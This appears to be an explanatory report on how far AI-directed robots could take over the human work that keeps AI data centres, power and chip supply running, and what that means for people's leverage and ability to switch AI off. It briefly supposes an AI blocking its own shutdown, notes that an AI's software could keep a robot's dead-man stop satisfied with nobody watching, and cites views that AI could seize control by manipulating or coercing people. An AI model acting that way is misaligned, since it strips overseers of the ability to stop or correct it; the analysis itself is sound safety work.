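# What happens to the balance of power if a general AI controls maintenance and humanoid robots

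## What would it mean for a general AI to control robots?

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents run on chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with their own cooling and power supplies. People make the chips, put up the buildings, run the power plants and replace whatever breaks. Robots directed by an AI could do some of this work. The AI would then be maintaining the machines it runs on, and people would lose the leverage they have because it needs them.

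Whether that loss is serious depends on what kind of AI it is and on who can still switch things off.

### General AI, misalignment and loss of control

A general AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, including directing a robot through unfamiliar tasks. Definitions vary. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes an AI that you could give a task as you would a skilled contractor, expecting a competent job at a competitive price. Binder judged in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds the term so vague that she tries to avoid it. She prefers to watch for "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human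 disappeared.

Binder's definition is about mental work, but it includes controlling robots. He argues that remote jobs, taken together, already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and a feel for how objects behave, so a system that could do all of them could also control a robot. He adds that the hardware has long been good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have also operated through them.

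That history is decent evidence about the hardware. The argument about the AI is weaker because "every remote job" includes steering a robot from another room, so the argument assumes most of its conclusion. An AI could do nearly all office work and still be bad at using a robot to handle a cable.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be hostile. For example, an AI assigned to keep a service online might block a shutdown because it would take the service offline.

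Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system without unacceptable harm or expense. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use a similar but stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, reproduced in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026): AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it would be impossible or would involve extreme harm or expense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition, under which people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and counts a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules as technically a small case.

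The words "acceptable cost" matter because an operator who can switch off an AI only by blacking out a city has little control over it.

Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other or do to it. People have leverage over an AI today partly because they can stop repairing it, powering it or working for it.

### Arms, wheels, legs and humanoids

The oldest type of industrial robot is the fixed arm, which works on whatever comes within reach. Binder notes that such arms have been more precise and more forceful than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. An arm on a wheeled base can travel between jobs, as long as the floor is flat. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which is about the size of a large dog, can also handle stairs and rough ground. A humanoid has arms, hands and legs roughly like a person's.

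None of these is best at everything. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a wheeled machine excels indoors, while a humanoid may do better on uneven terrain. The case for humanoids rests mainly on how buildings are designed. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that "the world is built for human movements", and getting around in it means reaching, bending and balancing in tight, cluttered spaces. Chip factories, substations and data centres have ladders, door handles, crawl spaces and screwdrivers. A robot that could manage all of these could take over jobs designed around human bodies without anyone rebuilding the workplace first.

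Binder doubts that robots will mostly look like people. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, so a clever controller can do a lot with a crude hand. And if a drill is mounted on a robot's arm, the robot doesn't need fingers to grip it. Binder's view seems right for new facilities, where designers can arrange everything around machines, but less convincing for existing plants and power lines. Humanoids therefore mainly affect how fast robots could replace people across the whole AI production chain (everything needed to make and run AI, from mines to data centres). Replacing people in any one part of that chain doesn't require humanoids.

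### How an AI runs a robot

Most robots in use today have no general AI. They follow a fixed program, or a person steers them remotely, and Parada says both kinds perform only narrow, repetitive sequences. The newer approach uses up to three layers of software, each faster and less general than the one above it.

The top layer is a planner, a language model that also takes in images or video. If someone tells it to replace a failed power supply in a server, the planner breaks the job into steps (go to the rack, find the unit, release the latch), passes them down one at a time, and checks the video to see whether each step worked. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is one such planner. Hansen and Xu had it call a Spot robot's existing navigation and arm functions to fetch a snack in response to a spoken command.

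Checking the work is still a weak point. When Hansen and Xu had the model sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just started to nearly finished, it picked the right band 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment when a key event happened, scoring 91.3%. A repair robot needs both skills, since a connector that is four-fifths of the way in looks a lot like one that is fully seated.

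Below the planner sits a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, give the anatomy of a widely used one, π0. It has three parts:

- a vision encoder with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which converts the pictures from three cameras into 768 units of data;
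- a language model with 2 billion parameters, which combines those units with the instruction;
- an "action expert" with 300 million parameters, which starts from a rough guess at the movement and refines it, ten times by default.

The model outputs a batch of 50 future actions for two arms with 14 joints in total. The robot can carry out many or only a few of these actions before it takes a new picture. Carrying out more of them makes its motion smoother, but the robot reacts later if something slips.

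The bottom layer keeps the robot balanced and handles contact with objects. This layer can be simple for a fixed arm, which can't fall over, but not for a humanoid, because lifting a box shifts its weight and taking a step changes its reach. Large models are too slow for this job, and relying on one alone leads to delayed or jerky motion, which *LeVERB* (2025) identifies as a particular problem for humanoids.

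*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes a robot control system with three layers. The top layer reasons slowly about goals. The middle layer uses cameras, touch sensors and data on the robot's posture to set target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer, a network with 10 million parameters, sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained that network in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's own demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help, completing 61 actions in four minutes.

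A trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany used the same division of labour. A DeepMind planner tracked the workflow while a separate action model moved a humanoid's arms and hands to sort metal brackets. The success rate was 96%, though the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind had not disclosed the number of attempts.

### Where the software runs, and what happens when the connection drops

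The bottom layer has to run on the robot. At 1,000 commands a second, there is one millisecond for each command, but Jiang and colleagues assume that even the newest Wi-Fi has a delay of 2.5 milliseconds, before any computing happens.

The middle layer could run either on the robot or in a data centre. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 could produce 19 batches of actions a second on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, and 314 on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The gap matters more for bigger models. The data-centre chip could run a version thirty times larger at almost ten batches a second, while the Thor could run a model a fifth that size at only about two. These figures are theoretical maximums, and a well-tuned real system reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Battery life is another reason to use a data centre. In tests reported in *EagleVLA*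 (2026), a robot carrying a powerful consumer graphics card ran for a sixth as long as one with a low-power chip.

Big models therefore tend to run in a data centre or on a server in the same building, and the robot then depends on its network. A fixed arm can use a cable, but a robot that walks or rolls needs a wireless link. Over a slow mobile connection to a distant data centre, Jiang and colleagues' estimate falls to fewer than four batches a second. Planners can tolerate more delay, so they are better suited to running remotely. DeepMind, for example, offers ER 2 to developers over the internet. But running models remotely is a choice about cost and quality, and not every company makes it. The planner in Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, ran on the robot, and DeepMind sells an action model for robots that have to work with no connection.

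Delayed signals can make a remotely controlled robot fail even when it stays connected. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots images up to 40 control steps old. Standard action models succeeded at most 3% of the time. The team then trained a model whose remote part supplies only "what to do", while a small part on the robot works out "how to do it now" from fresh images. This model succeeded on 64% to 78% of tasks. With a real arm and an extra second of delay, it completed eight of ten attempts with still objects and seven of ten with moving ones, while a rival method completed none. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a robot that loses contact for long still needs an onboard fallback.

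When contact stops altogether, the robot's response depends on how someone has set it up. Boston Dynamics' Spot robot doesn't need internet access, according to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, and it takes commands from other computers over a local link. The company's *Keepalive Service* gives a sample timetable for when a controlling computer stops communicating: log the event after 10 seconds, start an automatic return after 15, cut power to the motors after 25 and turn the whole robot off after 60. Controlling programs can add or remove such a timetable at any time, and the robot will operate without one.

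The robot also has a stop system that works like a dead man's handle on a train. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the motors have power only while every registered computer keeps checking in, and each check-in must include the answer to a small arithmetic problem from the robot. Since version 3.3 of the software, owners can run the robot without this system too. A correct answer shows that a program is responding, but not that a person is watching. If the AI's own software does the checking in, the motors stay powered even after the person at the controls walks away.

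### The repair loop

In a data centre, a general AI could direct robots to repair the computers it runs on. Suppose a server's power supply fails and monitoring software flags the fault. The AI, running on other servers in the same building, sends a robot to the rack. The robot replaces the dead unit with a spare, the server restarts, and the AI regains that computing power. Companies have begun testing robots on parts of this work.

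One such repair doesn't make the AI independent, because somebody still has to supply the spare parts, the electricity and the robot's own replacement joints. Cotra describes a fully independent version, in which swarms of robots maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. If the planner runs only in the building that has just lost power, the robots lose their planner when they need it. To survive a full blackout, the system would need a second site or capable models on the robots themselves.

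A narrow repair program gives the AI no control over its own maintenance. For example, a machine on a rail might swap out failed disks by running a fixed routine whenever it receives a fault code. The AI has no way to send it commands, and only the building's operators can change its settings. The AI still benefits from every repair, and the technicians who used to swap disks still lose their jobs, just as they would if the AI directed the work. But if the operators decide to let the AI's servers fail, they can turn the machine off, and the AI can't turn it back on. If they switch off the AI instead, the machine keeps fixing everything else in the building. When the AI directs the repairs, switching it off also stops repairs for every other customer in the building, which makes stopping it more disruptive.

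The difference is mainly in who can command the machine, not how clever it is. In practice, this is easy to change, because planners such as ER 2 can operate any control system that a developer lists as a tool. Once someone adds the disk-swapping machine to that list, the planner can command it too.

Arrangements in between differ in physical autonomy, meaning how far an AI can act on the physical world through machines without a person approving or carrying out the action. An AI might propose each repair and wait for a technician to agree, or people might keep some tasks entirely to themselves. Cotra gives the example of power plants. If humans kept building and maintaining them by hand, even a very capable AI might struggle to keep the grid running without us.

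### Two tests of power

"Balance of power" is vague, but two questions make it usable: which side can do without the other (the dependence test), and which side can stop the other (the stopping test).

The dependence test draws on an old political idea. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people and often do. He worries that full automation would put every government in that position. Applying the argument to AI systems requires a further assumption, that the AI has aims of its own and that needing people restrains it from pursuing them. A well-aligned AI would not be a threat merely because it needed nobody.

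If one company owns both the AI and the robots, leverage shifts first from its technicians to its managers. The AI becomes a separate party in the balance of power only if it acts against the wishes of whoever is supposed to be in charge of it.

The two tests can give different answers. An AI with a complete repair loop would no longer need people, but people could still stop it if they controlled a circuit breaker that its robots could not reach. Conversely, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing the people they needed. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can be enough. If an AI scrambled the control systems of a power grid and then crashed, the operators would be unable to run the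 grid, and nobody else would be running it.

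## How much human work keeps AI running today?

People are well ahead of AI on the dependence test today, because they managed without AI a few years ago and no AI can yet manage without them. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that removing the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%, however good the machinery. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without farmers.

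Output would continue for a while after human work stopped. Solar panels would keep producing power without their technicians, and servers already running would keep running if every quartz mine closed. Each layer of the AI production chain therefore needs two estimates: how long it would work without its workers, and how long AI would keep running after it failed. Nobody has tested this on a real chain, so the times below are rough estimates based on how such equipment is usually built and stocked. Each assumes that nothing else fails first.

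| Layer | What people do | How long it works without them | How long AI runs once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and cables | Replace failed parts, clean and reconnect cables | Years, with fewer machines working each year | The failed machine stops at once |
| Cooling | Service pumps and chillers, change filters, treat water | Weeks to months | Minutes |
| Backup power | Test generators, replace batteries, refill tanks | Months on standby, a day or two in use | Minutes at most, if the grid is down too |
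| Grid | Repair lines, restart plants after faults | Days to months | A day or two, on backup power |
| Fuel supply | Extract and deliver gas, coal and uranium | Hours to days | Days on gas, weeks on coal, over a year on nuclear |
| Spare parts | Make, ship and stock them | Weeks to months, until stocks run out | Years, at shrinking capacity |
| Chip factories | Repair and adjust machines, supply chemicals | Days | Years |
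| Mines | Operate and repair equipment, move ore | Hours to days | Years |

### Servers and cables

Most AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), usually eight to a server, and a large site nearly always has some out of service. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job at Meta using about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or roughly nine a day in all. Hardware problems caused 78% of the interruptions, and the most common was faulty GPU memory.

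Few of these interruptions need a person straight away. Meta's software usually finds the faulty server, drops it and restarts the job from the last saved copy. The 54-day training run for Llama 3, an earlier Meta model, had 419 unexpected interruptions, and Tom's Hardware reports that only three incidents took significant manual work. Faults are harder to trace when a chip gets a calculation wrong without raising an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to just seven servers, and the investigations took from hours to days.

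But dropping a server doesn't fix it. If the fault is physical, somebody has to reconnect the cable or replace the part, and until then the site has one fewer spare. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers, three of them spare, which had 17 failures in 55 days. In the worst case, with every failure permanently disabling a different server, the spares would have lasted about ten days. They would last longer in practice, because many faults recur on the same machines or don't need a repair. Three servers accounted for more than half of the withdrawals operators made, and the ten GPU errors with an identified cause were all of types that call for a restart, reset or reboot. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with four spare servers for 60 working ones and hardware trouble almost every week.

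### How fast would the chips run out?

If a fixed share *f* of the working GPUs fails each year and nobody repairs them, the share still working after *t* years is about exp(−*f* × *t*).

The Llama 3 run provides one value for *f*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), as cited in Lockwood's notes on the reliability of large computer systems, reports that failures included 148 faulty GPUs and 72 GPU memory faults among 16,384 GPUs. Together, that is 1.3% in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

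The newer Meta job had a lower failure rate. Of the 678 interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' table, 205 fell into the same two categories, or about 3.2% of GPUs a year if each server holds eight. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing a repair by the vendor. IBM's rate may well cover whole servers, which have many more parts that can break.

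| Source of the rate | Failures per year | Still working after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (2026) | 3.2% | 97% | 85% |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 9% | 91% | 64% |
| IBM, low end | 24% | 79% | 30% |
| IBM, high end | 60% | 55% | 5% |

The two Meta rates probably overstate permanent losses, because an interruption doesn't always mean a chip has died. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those where the job can simply restart on the same hardware. A restart was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and for 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. If the 73% applied to Llama 3, *f* would fall to about 2.4%, and 89% of the GPUs would last five years.

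On the other hand, hardware wears out, and the formula treats an old chip as no more likely to fail than a new one. The research group AI Impacts puts a GPU's life at about five to seven years. Newer models aren't always more reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, perhaps because it has more than twice as much memory. Still, based on Meta's figures, a lot of AI would keep running for years if chip failures were the only problem.

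Training new models would suffer long before that, because a training run needs thousands of chips to work in step. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each network link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs lasted five years on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. Real links can be far more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a failure rate at Alibaba of 0.057% a month for links between servers and their nearest switches, which would mean about one failure every 13 hours across 100,000 links.

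Counting every kind of fault, not just broken links, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, so the cluster spends only 44% of its time training. Their new method restarts only the affected group of chips, which raises that share to 80%. Answering users' questions takes far fewer chips at a time, so an unattended site could keep running its existing models well after failures had made training impractical.

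### Why cooling and power would stop the site first

The decay formula describes chips failing one by one, but a power or cooling fault can shut down a whole hall or building, including the chips that still work. If a site without repairs had a fault bad enough to stop it once a year on average, its chance of getting through five years would be exp(−5), or less than 1%, even at a chip failure rate that would leave 64% of the GPUs working. The once-a-year rate is only an illustration, but a site with no maintenance could easily fail more often.

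Data centres guard against such faults with duplicates, such as a second pump, power feed or switch. Alibaba connects each server to two switches for this reason. A duplicate keeps the site going while a technician repairs the first unit, but if no technician comes, the site has no backup when the duplicate fails.

Looking after this equipment is a separate job from looking after servers. According to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, critical facilities engineers maintain the chillers, generators and backup batteries. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (Xie and Li, 2023) says that regular preventive maintenance can avoid 30% to 40% of the outages that infrastructure hardware causes. It also says that staff have to be in the building because fitting enough fixed sensors and cameras to watch every piece of equipment is expensive, and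 because somebody has to go and look when an alarm goes off.

Cooling leaves the least room for error. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) notes that a hot server room can make GPUs overheat and produce memory and connection errors. Pumps and chillers can run by themselves for weeks, but if coolant stops flowing to a fully loaded rack, the chips slow down or switch themselves off in minutes at most.

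Backup power is designed for short outages. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the tanks on site typically hold a day or two of fuel. An AI that controlled its own workload could make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of its servers, but it would eventually need a tanker to deliver more and someone to connect the hose.

### The grid and its fuel

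Automatic systems already adjust power plants' output from second to second, and many hydroelectric, wind and solar sites have no permanent staff. A large gas plant typically employs a few dozen people and a nuclear plant several hundred. These workers inspect and repair equipment and decide what to do when something unusual happens. Line crews cut back trees, replace transformers and put fallen cables back up.

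AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI, because a grid has many parts that can break and people make the replacements. That seems right for an AI that had made no preparations. Guesses at how soon the power would fail range from days to months. When one line in a large connected grid fails, more current flows through the neighbouring lines, so a few storms without repair crews could break the grid into pieces. A dam wired directly to one data centre might keep running for much longer.

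Power plants differ in how long they can run without new fuel. Gas plants, the largest source of electricity in the United States, store little fuel on site and depend on pipelines, whose compressors also need maintenance. Coal plants usually keep several weeks' supply or more. American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, though a reactor that loses its connection to the grid will normally shut down long before its fuel runs out. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries. An AI with time to plan could choose one of these sources, and the cooling equipment or the electronics between the panels and the servers might well fail first.

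### Spare parts, chip factories and mines

Further up the supply chain, the work becomes more skilled and less urgent. An AI that lost every chip factory would still have the chips already in data centres, warehouses and shipping containers, and it could take working parts from broken servers. But it would lose the ability to grow and, after some years, to replace what wears out. To grow, according to Cotra, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and then put up new buildings and power plants to run them.

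TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has automated much of the routine work in its plants, but not the repairs. Each plant has between 2,000 and 5,000 machines, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. People can't manage the job of dispatching work to them, so TSMC uses AI. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be on site, while others could supervise from elsewhere. TSMC still had 83,825 employees, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, which projected more than 100,000 by the end of 2026.

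In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI points to manual workers AI still relies on, including miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person for the rest.

### Could anyone restart a chip factory from the textbooks?

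Some of what people contribute is knowledge rather than physical work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular problem, and much of that knowledge has never been written down. AI Impacts makes the same point about engineers who learn through apprenticeship, and adds that other organisations have struggled to copy them.

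Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work by then, because automating it is profitable. She also argues that an AI might become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply depends on the automation happening while the experts are still around to learn from. Lee isn't sure the incentive to automate is strong. If the routine tasks in a chip factory are already automatic, replacing the remaining staff would save some salaries without making the plant much faster. Cotra answers that the incentive is to build more factories, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the hard part of building them abroad is transferring the experts' knowledge. Their interviewer,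 Clara Collier, points out that the incentive is also weaker for the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of those.

The slow pace of the factory weakens the second reply. An advanced wafer takes around three months to make, and a smarter engineer can't make the machines run much faster. An AI could test single steps separately and compare far more sensor data than any person could, so the estimate of decades may be too pessimistic. But nobody knows how much of the necessary knowledge those tests would recover. AI Impacts argues that an AI couldn't be confident it could rebuild the supply chain unless it tried, and that people would spot a trial on that scale much more easily than they would spot deception about the AI's goals.

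Tacit knowledge is a much smaller obstacle for the inner layers. Replacing a power supply or a network cable is a documented job, and technicians at thousands of sites do it in much the same way.

### How many people is that?

Few of the people who keep AI running work at the data centres. A typical data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure in Fortune (2026). Built In reports 200 permanent jobs at Google's 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City and roughly 800 at Microsoft's two new data centres in Wisconsin. Oracle (2026) expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across its sites in four states.

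Building a data centre takes far more labour than running one. More than 8,000 construction workers have helped build Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that construction takes about five person-years of work per megawatt of new data-centre capacity and six per megawatt of new generation. On those figures, a 500-megawatt campus with its own new power supply would take 5,500 person-years to build, which is as much work as 200 permanent staff would do in 27.5 years. An AI could skip most of this work if its goal were only to keep running, but not if its goal were to multiply.

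National and global totals are larger but cover every kind of data centre, most of which have little to do with AI. Employment in American data centres rose from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to US Census Bureau figures carried by GIXtools. Alpha Apex Group's *How to Build a Data Center Workforce for 24/7 Operations* reports that Uptime Institute (2020) put the sector's worldwide staffing needs, from design and construction through to operation, at about 2 million full-time jobs in 2019, rising to nearly 2.3 million by 2025. Over half of the respondents in a later Uptime survey of more than 1,600 operators had trouble finding qualified staff, according to Murueta, in *Why is the AI data center boom running out of people*.

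Cotra's guess for the whole chain is much higher, at tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Lee agreed, but neither had a detailed count. Earlier in the conversation, Lee had also suggested tens of millions for a different case, a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and directed people through cameras and earpieces. When pressed, he said the number might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions. Their agreement is weak evidence because both were relying on intuition.

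Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, count the people it needs and track how the number shrinks. No full count seems to exist yet. Globaia has mapped AI's physical supply chain in an atlas with 109 stages and 213 dependencies between them, but the atlas doesn't count workers. In 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself and concludes that full independence could take more than a century. It is weak evidence about timing because Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, and it doesn't count workers either.

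A count depends on who is included. Data-centre staff and TSMC's employees together come to under 2.5 million, so a figure in the tens of millions has to come mostly from power, fuel, mining, transport and general manufacturing. Most people in those industries also serve everyone else, so counting all of them gives a much larger number than counting only the hours that go into AI. And if people do the mining, AI arguably also depends on the farmers who feed them.

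The number of people AI needs could fall much more slowly than the amount of work they do for it, partly because that work is spread across distant places. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, Lee says, somebody has to be there, ready to do whatever the machines can't, and that person can't also repair telephone lines in Texas.

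## What data-centre work can robots already do?

Robots already move racks and track inventory at several of Meta's data centres. Robots that swap cables or reseat parts, which is closer to a repair technician's work, are still in trials supervised by people. Companies are trying to automate these parts of the repair loop first, and are still a long way from automating all of it.

### Meta's trials

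Meta is testing robots from three companies in its data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). WIRED first reported the trials in August 2026, based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. Two Watney robots, each with two arms, have worked on network cables at the Altoona campus in Iowa since June 2025. At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, ABB machines reseat components, pulling them out and pushing them back in to restore the connection. Techstrong IT describes the ABB machines as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares them to scissor lifts. A Kinova Gen3 arm turns servers off and on again.

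Very simple machines can do some data-centre work. One is little more than a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a Mac Mini when someone sends it a command.

The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green status light from a red one. Workers complain that the robots spend too long charging, and some robots have to be moved between buildings by hand. A colour camera would presumably fix the light problem, but dense cabling is a more serious obstacle. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't ready for the amount of cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are racks built for large AI models and among the hardware that AI most depends on.

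The most quoted number from the trials comes from a Meta worker, who told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles if it succeeded. TechRadar turned this into a warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles, which is a much bigger claim. The figure is one person's guess about a machine that is still in testing, although that person presumably knows the job. Techstrong IT points out that it isn't an official Meta projection.

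Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, replied that there is a major shortage of skilled workers and that "we need more workers, not fewer". The company has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. The worker and the spokesperson could both be right, because Meta is building so much that it could hire more people overall while employing fewer technicians at each site.

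The electricians, mechanics and plumbers on Meta's list look after power and cooling, but none of the tasks reported from the trials involves a pump, a chiller or a generator. Meta's robots have therefore started with the repairs that are least urgent for keeping an AI running.

Technicians' jobs may change before robots can take them over. One worker quoted in Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) complained that Meta no longer wants people who can troubleshoot, only "smart hands" who can follow an AI's instructions without breaking anything. If that is true, people could lose the skill to run a site while still doing all the physical work.

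Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

### Why a rack full of cables is hard for a robot

Microsoft has published more detail on how a robot could do this work. Its *CRAFT* starts with networking equipment, where optical fibres plug into transceivers, small removable modules that convert between light and electrical signals. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, explains that one switch holds up to 96 transceivers and a rack can hold many switches, so a rack contains hundreds of optical cables. The cables block one another from view, look alike and change shape whenever a robot touches them. Technicians often tie them into bundles, which makes them stiffer and covers the ports near the edges.

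Touching the wrong cable can also cause a new fault. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that when technicians move fibres to reach a part, the links they touch can briefly lose data. A clumsy robot could easily break more connections than it repairs.

The robot built by Sarantopoulos and colleagues starts by photographing the port with two cameras. Software locates five points on the transceiver's pull tab, the strip a technician would tug to remove the transceiver, and maps the surrounding cables in 3D. A search program then looks for the gripper's shortest path to a spot just below the tab. There is often no clear path, so the program, unlike most such programs, lets the gripper push cables aside. It rules out moves that would drive the gripper straight into a cable or lift one that is blocking the port. The gripper has to end up within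 a millimetre of its target, with no other cable above it, so that it doesn't close on a neighbouring cable.

The planner succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes. A real robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, or 83.3%. The real-robot figure is more useful because the simulation tested only the path to the port, while the real robot also had to see the cables, grip the transceiver and reseat it. With only 30 trials, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to just over 90%.

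The conditions were also easier than in many real racks. The team used a single row of cables at moderate density, and most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables were packed more tightly. The software could have trouble with black pull tabs in dark surroundings, and the fixed camera position made it hard to handle transceivers mounted upside down or sideways. Access to working data centres is so restricted that even Microsoft's researchers found it difficult to collect images there, so they trained much of the system on synthetic ones.

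### Finding the port by force

A robot can use a camera to bring a plug close to its port, but the plug and the gripper tend to block the view of the last few millimetres, so Microsoft uses force feedback for that part. In a method called admittance control, the robot measures how hard the plug is pressing against something and adjusts its motion in response, a bit like an arm on a spring. Typically, a plug that is slightly off target hits the flat surface beside the port. The robot then presses lightly and slides the plug around until the resistance changes, which suggests that the tip is at the opening. Finally, it straightens the plug and pushes until it is seated.

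Microsoft says its robot used this approach to remove and replace every connector on a switch from an Nvidia GB200 system, the generation before the GB300. Microsoft calls the success rate high but gives no figure. This is consistent with Meta's verdict on the GB300, because replacing the connectors on one switch is a much smaller job than cabling a whole system.

In the densest racks, a gripper has no room to grasp a single cable and might get tangled. In *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation*, Khurana, Hogg and colleagues propose a tool that slides between the cables and parts them instead of gripping them. One arm holds the gap open while a second arm inserts the transceiver. The tool needs no force sensor and no separate plan for each cable. Microsoft tested it in simulation and on two real arms and reports successful insertions, but again gives no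 success rate.

Laying a new cable is harder still, and Hong and colleagues left it out of their early work. Chen, Chitambar and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the problem in *CRAFT* (unrelated to Microsoft's team of the same name). Their two-armed robot threads a cable around a series of fixtures, using a gripper that encloses the cable loosely and has rollers to stop it jamming. They report a success rate of 84.5% in 160 physical trials on a test board, across four levels of difficulty. Working on an open board is much easier than laying cable in a tray above a row of live racks.

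These figures are hard to compare because each team chose its own task. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) offers a common test, a small board that copies the tight spacing of a data-centre rack. A robot has to move a cable to the next port or carry out fibre maintenance. In the cable test, it passes only if the plug is fully seated and no other connection has been disturbed. Testers can make the job harder by adding cables.

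### From one repair to a self-maintaining data centre

When a network link fails, Microsoft's technicians usually start with the cheapest fix, reseating the transceiver, which works surprisingly often. If the fault comes back, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre, because dirt there often causes faults. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or the switch.

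Hong and colleagues built robots for the first two steps. One handles transceivers. The other detaches the fibre, inspects it, cleans it and puts everything back together. It can inspect a cable with eight fibre cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If it can't get the fibre clean, it requests human help. Most repairs in 2024 took days from start to finish, and urgent ones took hours. The team thinks robots could cut this to minutes, mainly because a failed link would no longer have to wait for a technician.

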